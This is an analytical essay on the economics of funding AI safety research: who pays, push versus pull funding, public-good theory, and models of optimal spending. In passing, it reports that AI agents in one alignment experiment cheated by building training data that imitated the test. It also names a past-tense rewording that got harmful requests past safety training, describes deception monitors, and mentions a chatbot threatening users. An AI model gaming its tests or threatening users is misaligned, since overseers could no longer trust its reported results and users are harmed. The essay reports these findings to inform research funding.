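# Paying for AI safety research: grants, prizes, purchase commitments and who bears the cost

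## AI safety research and the parties who could pay for it

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, do some of it, and universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes do the rest. The research costs money for whoever does it, and many of the people it protects never pay for it, so it is not obvious who should.

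*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by over 100 experts, concludes that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended or explain why a system gives a particular answer. Tests before release also do not reliably catch dangerous abilities. Products in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but nobody can yet give a comparable assurance for a large language model.

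Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, which makes models more able rather than safer. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may make it both safer and easier to sell. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that outsiders can detect and count computing power but have more trouble telling which kind of research it is used for. Anyone who pays a company for "safety" has the same trouble telling which kind they are funding.

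### What the research consists of and what it costs

Alignment research tries to make a model behave as its developers intend. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour on one data-centre chip, received a score on several tests and tried again. A separate check excluded any method that damaged the model's general ability. On deception, the agents tested 163 methods, and the best closed 82 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

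The agents were cheap to run, at roughly $4 an hour each in model usage. Five of them working for the full 48 hours allowed would cost about $960, excluding the cost of chips. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers $150 an hour, for up to eight hours each, to propose their own methods, or as much as $1,200 per person. The agents' best methods beat the human ones, but the agents had dozens of attempts and the humans had only one. The team sees the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests and refining what the agents find.

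Cheap results on small models can mislead, though. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which nine agents looked for ways to train a stronger model under the supervision of a weaker one. They recovered 97 percent of the performance that weak supervision would otherwise lose, while two of the company's own researchers recovered 23 percent after a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in model usage and training. However, the models were small and freely available, and the gain vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Researchers need access to a frontier model to test whether a fix works on one. Chen and colleagues ran an early trial on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's large models, but two of the three worked at Anthropic.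 A university group could not have bought that access at any ordinary price.

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Training sets a model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. One practical use of this research is to build monitors that track a model's internal activity as it answers and flag patterns that tend to accompany deception. Researchers can build one by recording that activity during many honest and dishonest answers, then fitting a simple classifier to separate the two. Bengio and colleagues rate such monitors as potentially efficient but not yet robust or reliable. The work mainly requires skilled people and access to the weights. Money cannot replace that access, so a well-funded researcher who can only use a model through a chat window cannot do this work.

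Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave. In red-teaming, a common form of evaluation, testers act as attackers. Researchers found that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. A discovery like that needs very little computing power, and nearly all of its cost is the time of skilled people, who are expensive to hire. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles. Senior technical staff in the European offices of leading AI companies can earn $241,000 to $422,000 before any shares, and some roles pay over $724,000.

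Larger evaluations, such as tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack, can also require special access to the model and a lot of computing power. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models, has priority access to national supercomputers, but the European Union's AI Office has not yet made clear where its computing power will come from.

Security and verification work protects AI systems from theft and tampering, and lets one party check another's claims about what it is doing with them. For example, an inspector could check that a company is keeping to an agreed limit by using a mechanism on the chips that confirms which authorised processes are running. Bengio and colleagues caution that such mechanisms cannot detect every kind of threat and that some need specialised hardware. The costs therefore look more like those of an engineering programme, including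 chip designers' salaries and new equipment. The work also needs the cooperation of the data centre's owner.

Most academics have far less computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Four processors of the right type would be enough to repeat one of the half-hour training runs on a small model, but not to reproduce a leading model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers also keep some of their most capable systems in-house, so a funder who wants independent research on those systems has to negotiate access as well as pay for the work.

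### Who could pay

The developer is the obvious first candidate to pay for safety research. Its shareholders receive less if it spends more on safety than it can recover, and its customers may face higher prices or worse service. Taxpayers can pay through government institutes, grants and tax relief, and philanthropists can donate. An insurer that covers developers against claims has a reason to support research that makes claims rarer, and can try to recover the expense through premiums. Other countries' governments could also contribute, because a safer model protects people far from where the research took place. Later generations may have to repay public debt or live with dangers that nobody studied in time, but they cannot be consulted or provide money now.

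That last case shows why it helps to ask separately who does the research, who hands over the money, and who ultimately bears the cost. These are often different parties.

| Arrangement | Who does the research | Who hands over the money | Who ends up poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute with its own staff | The institute | The treasury | Taxpayers now, or later ones if the government borrows |
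| Developer's in-house team | The developer | The developer | Shareholders, customers or both |
| In-house team with a research tax credit | The developer | The developer, which then owes less tax | Taxpayers for the credited part; shareholders or customers for the rest |
| Foundation grant to a university | The university | The foundation | Causes the foundation would otherwise have supported; taxpayers too, where gifts reduce tax |
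| Testing that an insurer commissions | Independent testers | The insurer | The insurer's shareholders, or policyholders through premiums |

The last column is the hard one to fill in, as Anthropic's accounts illustrate. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.3 billion and made an operating loss of $693 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, more than half of it for computing and infrastructure, and revenue from customers covered roughly 96 percent. Investors don't seem to have paid the other 4 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. On that reading, investors have risked a great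 deal of money but have so far lost very little of it.

Neither figure shows who would bear the cost of an *additional* $100 million of safety research. If Anthropic could raise its prices without losing business, its customers would bear it. If competitors held prices down, shareholders would. Customers could also bear some of the cost without a price rise. Gan reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that its computing power forms "a single, fungible pool" and that demand has historically exceeded capacity. When chips are scarce, moving one to safety research takes it away from other work. If the chip had been answering customers' queries, they get less service for their money. If it had been training the next model, they wait longer for that model. A rule that "the developer pays" may therefore protect customers less than it appears to.

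### Paying for the attempt or for the result

The timing and conditions of a payment also determine who bears the loss when research fails. In *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, a guide for governments, Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) distinguish contracts that pay for effort (push funding) from contracts that pay for success (pull funding). Push funding, such as a grant, is paid before or during the work, and the recipient keeps it whatever the outcome. With pull funding, such as a prize, the funder promises a sum in advance and pays it only if somebody delivers the result.

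Suppose six researchers want to build a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags statements the model internally represents as false. The costs in this example are roughly realistic. Paying each researcher $250,000 a year for two years comes to $3 million, and computing power adds $1 million. Everyone agrees that the project has a one in four chance of success.

Under push funding, a government gives the laboratory $4 million at the start. If the detector does not work, taxpayers have spent $4 million on a negative result, which may have some value to other researchers. The laboratory has paid for its staff and chip rental out of the grant, but it has lost time and perhaps some standing with the next funder.

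Under pull funding, the same government announces a prize for any detector that catches 95 percent of the false statements in a secret set of test conversations while wrongly flagging no more than 1 percent of the honest ones. The laboratory has to find the $4 million itself. If it fails, the government pays nothing, and whoever backed the attempt bears the loss. The backers might be investors in a start-up, a university drawing on its general budget, or employees who agreed to wait for their wages.

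A government that offers prizes instead of grants still pays for failed attempts, because the prizes have to be large enough to make up for the losers' expenses. Suppose a project costs $4 million and has a one-in-four chance of winning a prize. The laboratory needs a prize of $16 million to break even on average, so the government's expected payment is $4 million, the same as a grant for the project would cost. Pull funding changes who loses money when a particular attempt fails, but it has much less effect on who pays for failure over the long run.

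The delay before payment makes pull funding even more expensive. If the laboratory's investors want an average return of 10 percent a year, the $4 million they put in at the outset has to become $4.84 million after two years, and the prize has to rise to about $19.4 million. A government that borrowed $4 million at 4 percent to make the grant would owe about $4.33 million by then, so the prize costs about half a million dollars more in expectation. Clancy and colleagues identify this gap between private and public borrowing costs as a drawback of pull funding. The extra cost grows with the length of the project.

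In return, the government gets a stronger incentive. A team that earns nothing for a failed detector has reason to drop a failing approach early, and a team that privately doubts its idea has reason not to enter. A grant provides less of this incentive, although the hope of a second grant provides some. But good teams without wealthy backers also stay away. Clancy and colleagues warn that losing those teams can outweigh the extra effort from the ones that remain, so a prize can lower the overall chance of success. One compromise is milestone payments, which release part of the money as the work passes agreed stages. For example, the government might pay $1 million for a detector that works on a single small model and hold back the rest.

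A prize also needs a winning criterion that both sides can recognise. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a problem that a government can name without being able to say what a verifiably safe system would look like. That seems right for the field as a whole but too pessimistic for parts of it, since accepted tests exist for a number of specific faults, and the experiment on deception and sycophancy depended on them. Even there, Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, in some cases by building training data that imitated the test. A laboratory with nearly $20 million depending on a test score would have at least as much reason to cheat.

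## Whether AI safety research is a public good

A grant or a prize buys something extra only if the research would otherwise go undone. Economists' standard explanation for why private buyers leave useful work undone is that the work is a public good. The term does not refer to who supplies the good, since companies and governments can each produce both public and private goods.

A public good is both non-rivalrous and non-excludable. A good is non-rivalrous if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, a property the economist Paul Samuelson singled out in 1954. It is non-excludable if the supplier cannot keep non-payers from using it, a criterion Richard Musgrave introduced in 1959. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives examples. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat it too, but both can enjoy the same symphony. If Bob pays for a streetlight,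 he cannot stop Sally from benefiting. Rice has neither property, while national defence has both and is therefore a public good.

Some goods have only one of the two properties of a public good. A cinema can turn away people without tickets, but one more viewer in a half-empty room takes nothing from the others. Economists call this a club good. Fish in the open sea are a common resource because nobody can fence them off and every fish that one boat catches leaves one fewer for the rest.

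An externality is an effect on someone who took no part in a transaction. Every public good has external benefits, but so do many other things. A beekeeper who sells honey also pollinates the neighbour's orchard, though the honey is a private good. Similarly, if a bank pays to make its own chatbot harder for fraudsters to manipulate, people who never bank there may be slightly safer, but the bank has still bought a private product for its own reasons.

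These categories shift with technology and law. Anyone with a receiver could listen to radio broadcasts until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who didn't pay. Once an idea is public, it is hard to stop others from using it unless a patent protects it. Whether research is a public good therefore depends largely on the decision to publish. A method can be excludable while a company keeps it in internal files and become a public good when it appears in a journal.

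### Samuelson's condition and the five developers

A buyer of an ordinary good keeps buying until the next unit is worth no more to them than it costs. With a public good everyone uses the same unit, so the right comparison is between its cost and what it is worth to all of them together. This is Samuelson's condition:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Each MB is the marginal benefit to one person, or what one more unit is worth to them, and MC is the marginal cost of that unit. Society should keep providing the good until the sum of the MBs equals MC. Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* explains that the rule for ordinary goods is a special case. Nobody else values your bread, for example, so the sum has only one term. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, adds that the rule holds only if the taxes paying for the good don't distort people's choices. If a tax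 discourages work or investment, a public dollar may cost the economy more than a dollar.

Suppose a $10 million project would produce a better test for deception in AI models. Five developers would each gain $3 million from it, and the public would gain $40 million. The total gain of $55 million far exceeds the cost, but no single developer will pay $10 million to gain $3 million.

The five developers could split the cost, each paying $2 million and coming out $1 million ahead. But any one of them would do better by staying out and getting its $3 million gain for free, because the other four would still have reason to go ahead, paying $2.5 million each for a $3 million gain. If two stay out, the remaining three would each have to pay $3.33 million, which is more than they would gain, so the project would not go ahead.

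This is free riding. Cullity, in *The Free Rider Problem*, gives three conditions that together can produce it: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, contributing costs a member more than it returns to that member, and one member's choice has little effect on the others. The last condition is doubtful for five companies that watch each other closely. Each could sign a contract to pay only if the other four do, and then none would gain by refusing. Free riding is a much harder problem among the public, whose $40 million might amount to ten cents each for 400 million people, too little for anyone to negotiate a contract over.

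Even under a perfect agreement, the developers would stop funding the project too early. Suppose the project could continue for two more stages, each costing another $10 million and each worth less than the one before.

| Stage, at $10m each | Gain to each of five developers | Gain to the public | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3m | $40m | $55m |
| Second | $1m | $12m | $17m |
| Third | $0.4m | $5m | $7m |

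Under Samuelson's condition, society should fund the first two stages and skip the third. The developers acting together would fund only the first, because the second is worth just $5 million to them. A government could pay for the second stage, but it would have to find out what the stage was worth. That is difficult because people who expect to be charged in proportion to the benefit they report have a reason to understate it.

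If the other numbers stay the same but one developer has many more customers than its rivals and would gain $12 million from the first stage, it pays the whole $10 million itself and ends up $2 million ahead. Its four rivals and the public receive benefits worth $52 million for nothing. The spillover would be the same if a developer with only $3 million to gain paid, but that developer has no reason to. So spillovers alone do not imply underfunding, because it also matters whether anyone's own gain exceeds the cost.

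Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for parties that gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever anyone else does. They have powerful states in mind, but a large developer fits the description too. A government that paid for the first stage here would get no additional research, because the large developer would fund it anyway. Donors to AI safety face this risk more generally. If the second stage were worth $4 million to the large developer, it would still go unfunded, even though everyone together would gain $20 million.

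### Six hard cases

AI safety research varies a lot in who can use it and who can charge for it, so it is better to apply the term "public good" to particular pieces of research than to the whole field.

A published interpretability method is about as close to a public good as research gets, because any number of people can use it and nobody can withdraw it. But applying it requires model weights, chips and skilled staff, which are not freely available. The public still benefits if a developer uses the method to find a dangerous fault, whether or not the public paid.

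Training that makes a product more obedient is closer to a private good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. It began as a safety technique, but *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that it also made chatbots much more helpful. The developer can charge for the improved model and cut off anyone who does not pay. The published method is still a public good, but a company that expects to sell a better product needs outside money much less to develop the method.

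A developer that keeps a safeguard secret can exclude some people from its benefits but not everyone. If a developer builds a filter that catches attempts to design a pathogen and tells nobody how it works, rival developers cannot copy it, but nobody can exclude the public from the lower risk of an epidemic. Olson's example of such a partial public good was a parade, which people whose windows overlook the route can watch for free, while those who want a seat in the stands must pay. Publishing a safeguard might also destroy some of its value by helping attackers get around it. Delaney and colleagues think that, for this reason, companies may be especially likely to withhold research on resisting attacks. Sharing the filter confidentially among developers would make it a club good, which may be the best arrangement available.

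An evaluation of one company's model is partly a public good if the company publishes the results, because regulators and other researchers can all read them. But most of the information concerns one product, and it loses much of its value when the company replaces that product. The company also needs the information to decide whether to release the model. A building's owner normally pays for its safety inspection, and for similar reasons the company should normally pay for the evaluation.

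A shared benchmark, a standard test that anyone can run on any model, comes closer to being a public good. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) classes a benchmark as non-rivalrous and non-excludable once it serves as a public standard. But benchmarks become less useful over time because more capable models need harder questions. Later models are also likely to have seen the questions during training, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) warns. Heavy use now can therefore make a benchmark less useful later, which is a kind of rivalry, and somebody has to keep paying for replacements.

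A safety finding that also raises capability might not be good for everyone. Better interpretability, for example, could help people oversee a model but also build a more powerful and riskier one. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Samuelson's sum can include such harms as negative marginal benefits. Suppose the original $10 million project, with its total gain of $55 million, also speeds up a dangerous capability, with an expected harm to the public of $50 million. The sum falls to $5 million, which is less than the project's cost, so society should not fund it. The developers may want the project more than before, because they can sell the new capability. A subsidy would then go to work that needs no subsidy and isn't worth its cost to society. A modest safety improvement could have a similar effect if it led a company to release a model that it would otherwise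 have held back.

### The argument that companies will spend too little

The usual argument starts from the fact that safety research benefits people who do not pay for it. The company that does the research cannot charge them, and it chooses projects by comparing its own gain with its own cost. Some research that is worth doing for society is therefore not worth doing for any company, and it does not happen unless somebody else pays.

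An AI system can harm people who are not the company's customers, and that harm does not appear in the company's accounts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that can produce fake intimate images of real people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that exploratory research has large fixed costs before anyone knows whether it will succeed. This is a reason to expect exploratory work to be especially hard to fund, although the paper does not say how much of the research that AI safety needs is exploratory.

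It is less clear that companies consider only their own profit. Delaney and colleagues note that concern about large-scale risks was an important motive for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, and that the values of staff and leaders could lead a company to do more than profit would justify. They left values out of their analysis, partly because rising financial stakes may make companies more profit-driven.

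A more serious objection is that developers can profit from making their models safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model of one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to handle bookings. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers but the developer's does not. The developer and the agencies can all make such accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training. The developer first decides how much to collect, then bargains with each agency over an access fee, and each agency then decides how much training of its own to add. The developer has a reason to invest even though accidents cost it nothing directly, because it can charge a higher fee for a safer model.

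In the model, competition generally pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. By Tsoy's formulas, if the agencies pay a subscription and also do some safety training themselves, the developer's investment is φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the level that would be best for the industry. Here φ is the developer's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its general training data carry over to the agencies' tasks. Both lie between 0 and 1. If both are one half, the developer collects only a quarter of the ideal amount of data. The chatbots end up just as safe in this case, but only because every agency pays separately to fill the same gap.

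This is a decent reply to the claim that the market gives developers no reason to invest in safety. However, Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the main version of the economic model counts harm from accidents only where it costs the agencies money. Travel agencies won't pay a higher fee to protect strangers from someone else's misuse of the same AI model.

Reputation and the threat of lawsuits give companies a reason to prevent some of those harms. They work best when people can trace the damage to a company, as they could when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users, and badly when the harm is slow and diffuse or arises from several companies' systems interacting. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits is a weaker deterrent for the largest disasters. Liability can also discourage research. Delaney and colleagues describe experiments in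 which researchers build a small deceptive model to study how deception works. A company that runs such experiments may create evidence that it knew about a danger, and a court could hold that against it.

There is little data on how strong these incentives are. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws on other industries to argue that firms tend to underinvest in safety when competition is fierce, fixed costs are high and each additional sale costs little. It adds that the fear of losing users' trust could lead firms to invest more, and it notes a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. Tsoy's model contributes to the theory but does not provide this data.

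Some safety research pays for itself by speeding up capability research or improving the product. This weakens the argument for subsidising that research, but not the argument for subsidising other safety research. A company could spend heavily on "safety" overall and still neglect all safety research that has no commercial use.

The conclusion also depends on only companies paying for the research, and sometimes others pay too. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to an attempt to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, an approach on which the leading companies had published very little. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that companies on their own would fund too little of some kinds of safety research, but it cannot establish that total spending is too low.

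### What companies have published

If companies favour profitable research, their publications should reflect that. Delaney and colleagues looked for papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 on ways to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They found 80 papers and assigned each to one of 11 categories. The team corrected its first version because a fault in its code had left out relevant papers.

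Thirty-one papers covered better use of human feedback, 19 covered interpretability, 10 covered resistance to unusual or hostile inputs and 9 covered safety evaluations. The other 11 covered power-seeking, honesty, removing dangerous knowledge, systems that are safe by design and deliberately misaligned test models. No paper covered risks from interactions between AI systems or how to control a model that might be working against its developer.

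The pattern partly fits the theory. Human feedback had the clearest commercial payoff and the most papers. Interpretability fits less well because its payoff is indirect. Anthropic alone produced 12 of the interpretability papers, which may reflect the company's history and values more than any general incentive. Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to stay neglected without outside money: interactions between AI systems, safety by design and deliberately misaligned test models.

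Paper counts are a rough guide, though. They leave out work that companies keep secret for commercial or security reasons, and a paper that took two people a month counts as much as one that took a large team a year. The search also missed some relevant DeepMind research on interactions between AI systems. The review's data end in July 2024, so it doesn't cover more recent work.

A somewhat newer count by Strauss and colleagues covers January 2020 to March 2025. It compares five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) with six leading American universities, and finds 383 corporate and 795 academic papers on safety and reliability. After credit for joint papers is divided among the authors' institutions, safety and reliability make up 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 percent of the universities'. By this measure, companies seem no less interested in safety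 than academics. But the definition is much broader than the one Delaney and colleagues used, and it includes reliability work that customers will pay for, so the difference between 80 papers and 383 is not evidence of growth.

The companies published much less on what happens once a product is in use. Only 4 percent of their papers, and 6 percent of the universities', covered subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine or finance. Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so the shares are approximate. They also found signs that total publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. If so, a company could do more safety research while contributing less to public knowledge.

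*Whose Safety?* (2026) uses a larger and more recent collection of 69,290 papers that ten major venues accepted from 2020 to 2025, but it tracks safety research by year and venue rather than by company. Raw counts of safety papers mislead because the total number of papers also changes. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted 1,898 of these papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, so the number of safety papers there could have doubled while their share fell.

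### Whether the label helps

The paper by Blomquist and colleagues, published in March 2025 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest attempt covered here to apply the public good label to AI safety worldwide. Its 16 authors conclude that the knowledge produced by safety research often has the character of a public good, and that markets may supply too little of it. They do not extend this to the inputs, because computing power, research money and specialist staff are all rivalrous and excludable. They treat the label as a useful way to think about cooperation, and end with research questions rather than policy recommendations. They add that some safety goods depend on the best single effort and others on the weakest participant, which affects how countries might share the cost.

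Several of their doubts concern what would happen if governments treated safety research as a public good. Companies might invest less in it if they expected to have to give the results away. Countries might refuse to share findings that could help a rival build more capable systems. Developers might describe ordinary capability research as safety research to attract support. The authors suggest separating work that carries less of this risk, such as monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms, from work that is hard to disentangle from capability research, such as alignment research and improvements in reliability, though they put some evaluation methods in each group.

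They also worry that when many parties share a responsibility, none of them may act on it. At present people can reasonably demand that the leading developers and the states that host them make their systems safe. Calling safety a global public good might weaken that demand.

This last doubt seems to me the most important for deciding who pays.

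## How much a society should spend on reducing AI risk

Spillovers are a reason to expect too little spending on AI safety, but they do not show how much would be enough. Samuelson's condition would show this if someone could put a dollar value on safer AI for everyone it protects. Governments routinely price reductions in the risk of death, and two works apply that method to AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds a small economic model and derives the share of national income a society should spend. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the cost-benefit test that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution rules. Both conclude that current spending is far too low, but they rest on very different assumptions about what the money would achieve.

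### The price of a small risk of death

The value of a statistical life is the total people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that together prevent one death on average. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Agencies estimate what people would pay by asking them, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

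Jones values a statistical life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than US GDP per person, about $85,000 a year. Most of his large spending estimates come from this multiplication. It stretches the evidence, because someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a tiny risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a risk a hundred times larger. Jones's full model partly allows for this by assuming that each additional dollar of lost consumption hurts more than the last.

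He regards a 1 percent risk from AI as conservative. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley cite an earlier survey with a median of 5 percent, but that figure covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, while the value of a statistical life prices only death. Some economists doubt that the risk is so high. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans recalls that the people at a 2025 conference who saw a good chance of AI killing everyone came mostly from Silicon Valley.

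Jones got the idea for his calculation from the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If AI is at least as dangerous, he reasons, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He concedes that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier model he built with two colleagues implied that society would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent. The comparison is also weak because effectiveness is harder to judge for AI. Officials could see within weeks whether infections were falling, but nobody has a similar measure of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

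### Jones's model

One person represents the whole of society. During a first period, which lasts ten years in the main case, this person has an income y, consumes c and spends the remaining x on reducing the risk. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x). If that does not happen, the danger is over, and the person consumes all their income from then on. They choose x to make this as large as possible:

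u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is utility, the satisfaction they get from consuming now, V is the utility of the rest of their life, and β discounts it because it comes later. Spending one more dollar on safety costs them the utility of consuming that dollar, written u′(c). In return, the risk falls by −δ′(x), and they gain that much more chance of enjoying the rest of their life. At the best level of spending, the cost and the gain are equal:

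u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c turns this into a formula for s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s/(1−s) = elasticity × risk × value of remaining life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life is a multiple of yearly consumption, about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year.

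As a rough example, Jones assumes an elasticity of 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. The formula gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and s is almost the same. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal", but in March he softened this to "could be optimal". The softer wording is right, because the formula applies only if some spending is worthwhile, and nobody has measured the elasticity, for which 0.01 is a value he finds plausible.

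To get beyond the rough case, Jones needs a curve that relates spending to risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent if society spends nothing, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. A second year's GDP removes half of the removable part that remains, and so on. The table gives his results as a share of GDP in each year of the period. A problem with the units, explained below, affects all of them.

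| Case | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains, % |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
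| Twenty years until the danger | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5 | 0.56 |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk, society should spend less than in the baseline because it removes most of that risk sooner. Only the last row counts future people, in a number equal to the present population.

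Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers at random. The initial risk could be anything from 0 to 2 percent, for example, and the removable share anything from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 percent. The large number of runs makes these results precise, but they still depend on the ranges he chose. The average is not a recommended budget, because Jones calculated the best budget separately for each set of numbers, whereas a real society has to choose one budget without knowing which numbers are right.

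These figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper, which later became a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume. In the published abstract, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most cases. The period of danger is now "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade, as it was in the working paper. In a January 2026 article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reported the same average of just over 8 percent and the same third of cases with no spending. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek note in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that NBER guidelines rule out policy recommendations, so the chapter does not formally propose a budget.

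### When the right amount is zero

Society should spend nothing if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones expresses this approximately as

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the length of the period in years, and WTP is what society would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, WTP is 0.6. The average person has 40 years left to live, but only 30 by the time the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the value of a life to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption, and half of 1 percent of 120 is 0.6. The left side of the condition is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the cut-off. It would fall to 0.6 if spending were five times less effective, and to 0.3 if the initial risk were only 0.1 percent. In either case the best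 budget would be zero.

The T in this condition looks like a mistake. If removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, removing half of it is worth 0.3. In the baseline, removing that half costs a full year of GDP, which is more than it is worth whether society pays at once or over ten years. The extra factor of ten seems to arise because Jones measures spending against ten years of income but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. The same mismatch affects the whole table. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, more than twice what the person in the model would pay to remove all of the removable risk.

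This objection is simple arithmetic on Jones's numbers, not a published criticism, and he may have an answer to it. If it is correct, his results for a ten-year period apply to risks ten times larger than the ones he states. The 8.3 percent budget would suit an initial risk of 5 percent, and the 15.8 percent budget a risk of 10 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, the right budget would be zero. In the rough case, 1.8 percent of GDP a year would become 0.18 percent. The survey medians of 5 and 10 percent would still justify enormous spending, but a cautious estimate of the risk would no longer lead to much the same conclusion.

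### What a dollar buys

A simpler test doesn't require the model. If a life is valued at $10 million, sparing 330 million Americans a 1 percent risk of death is worth $33 trillion. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year, or about $310 billion, costs $3.1 trillion over a decade. Without discounting, that spending would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify". Over a decade, that budget would have to lower the risk by 0.03 points.

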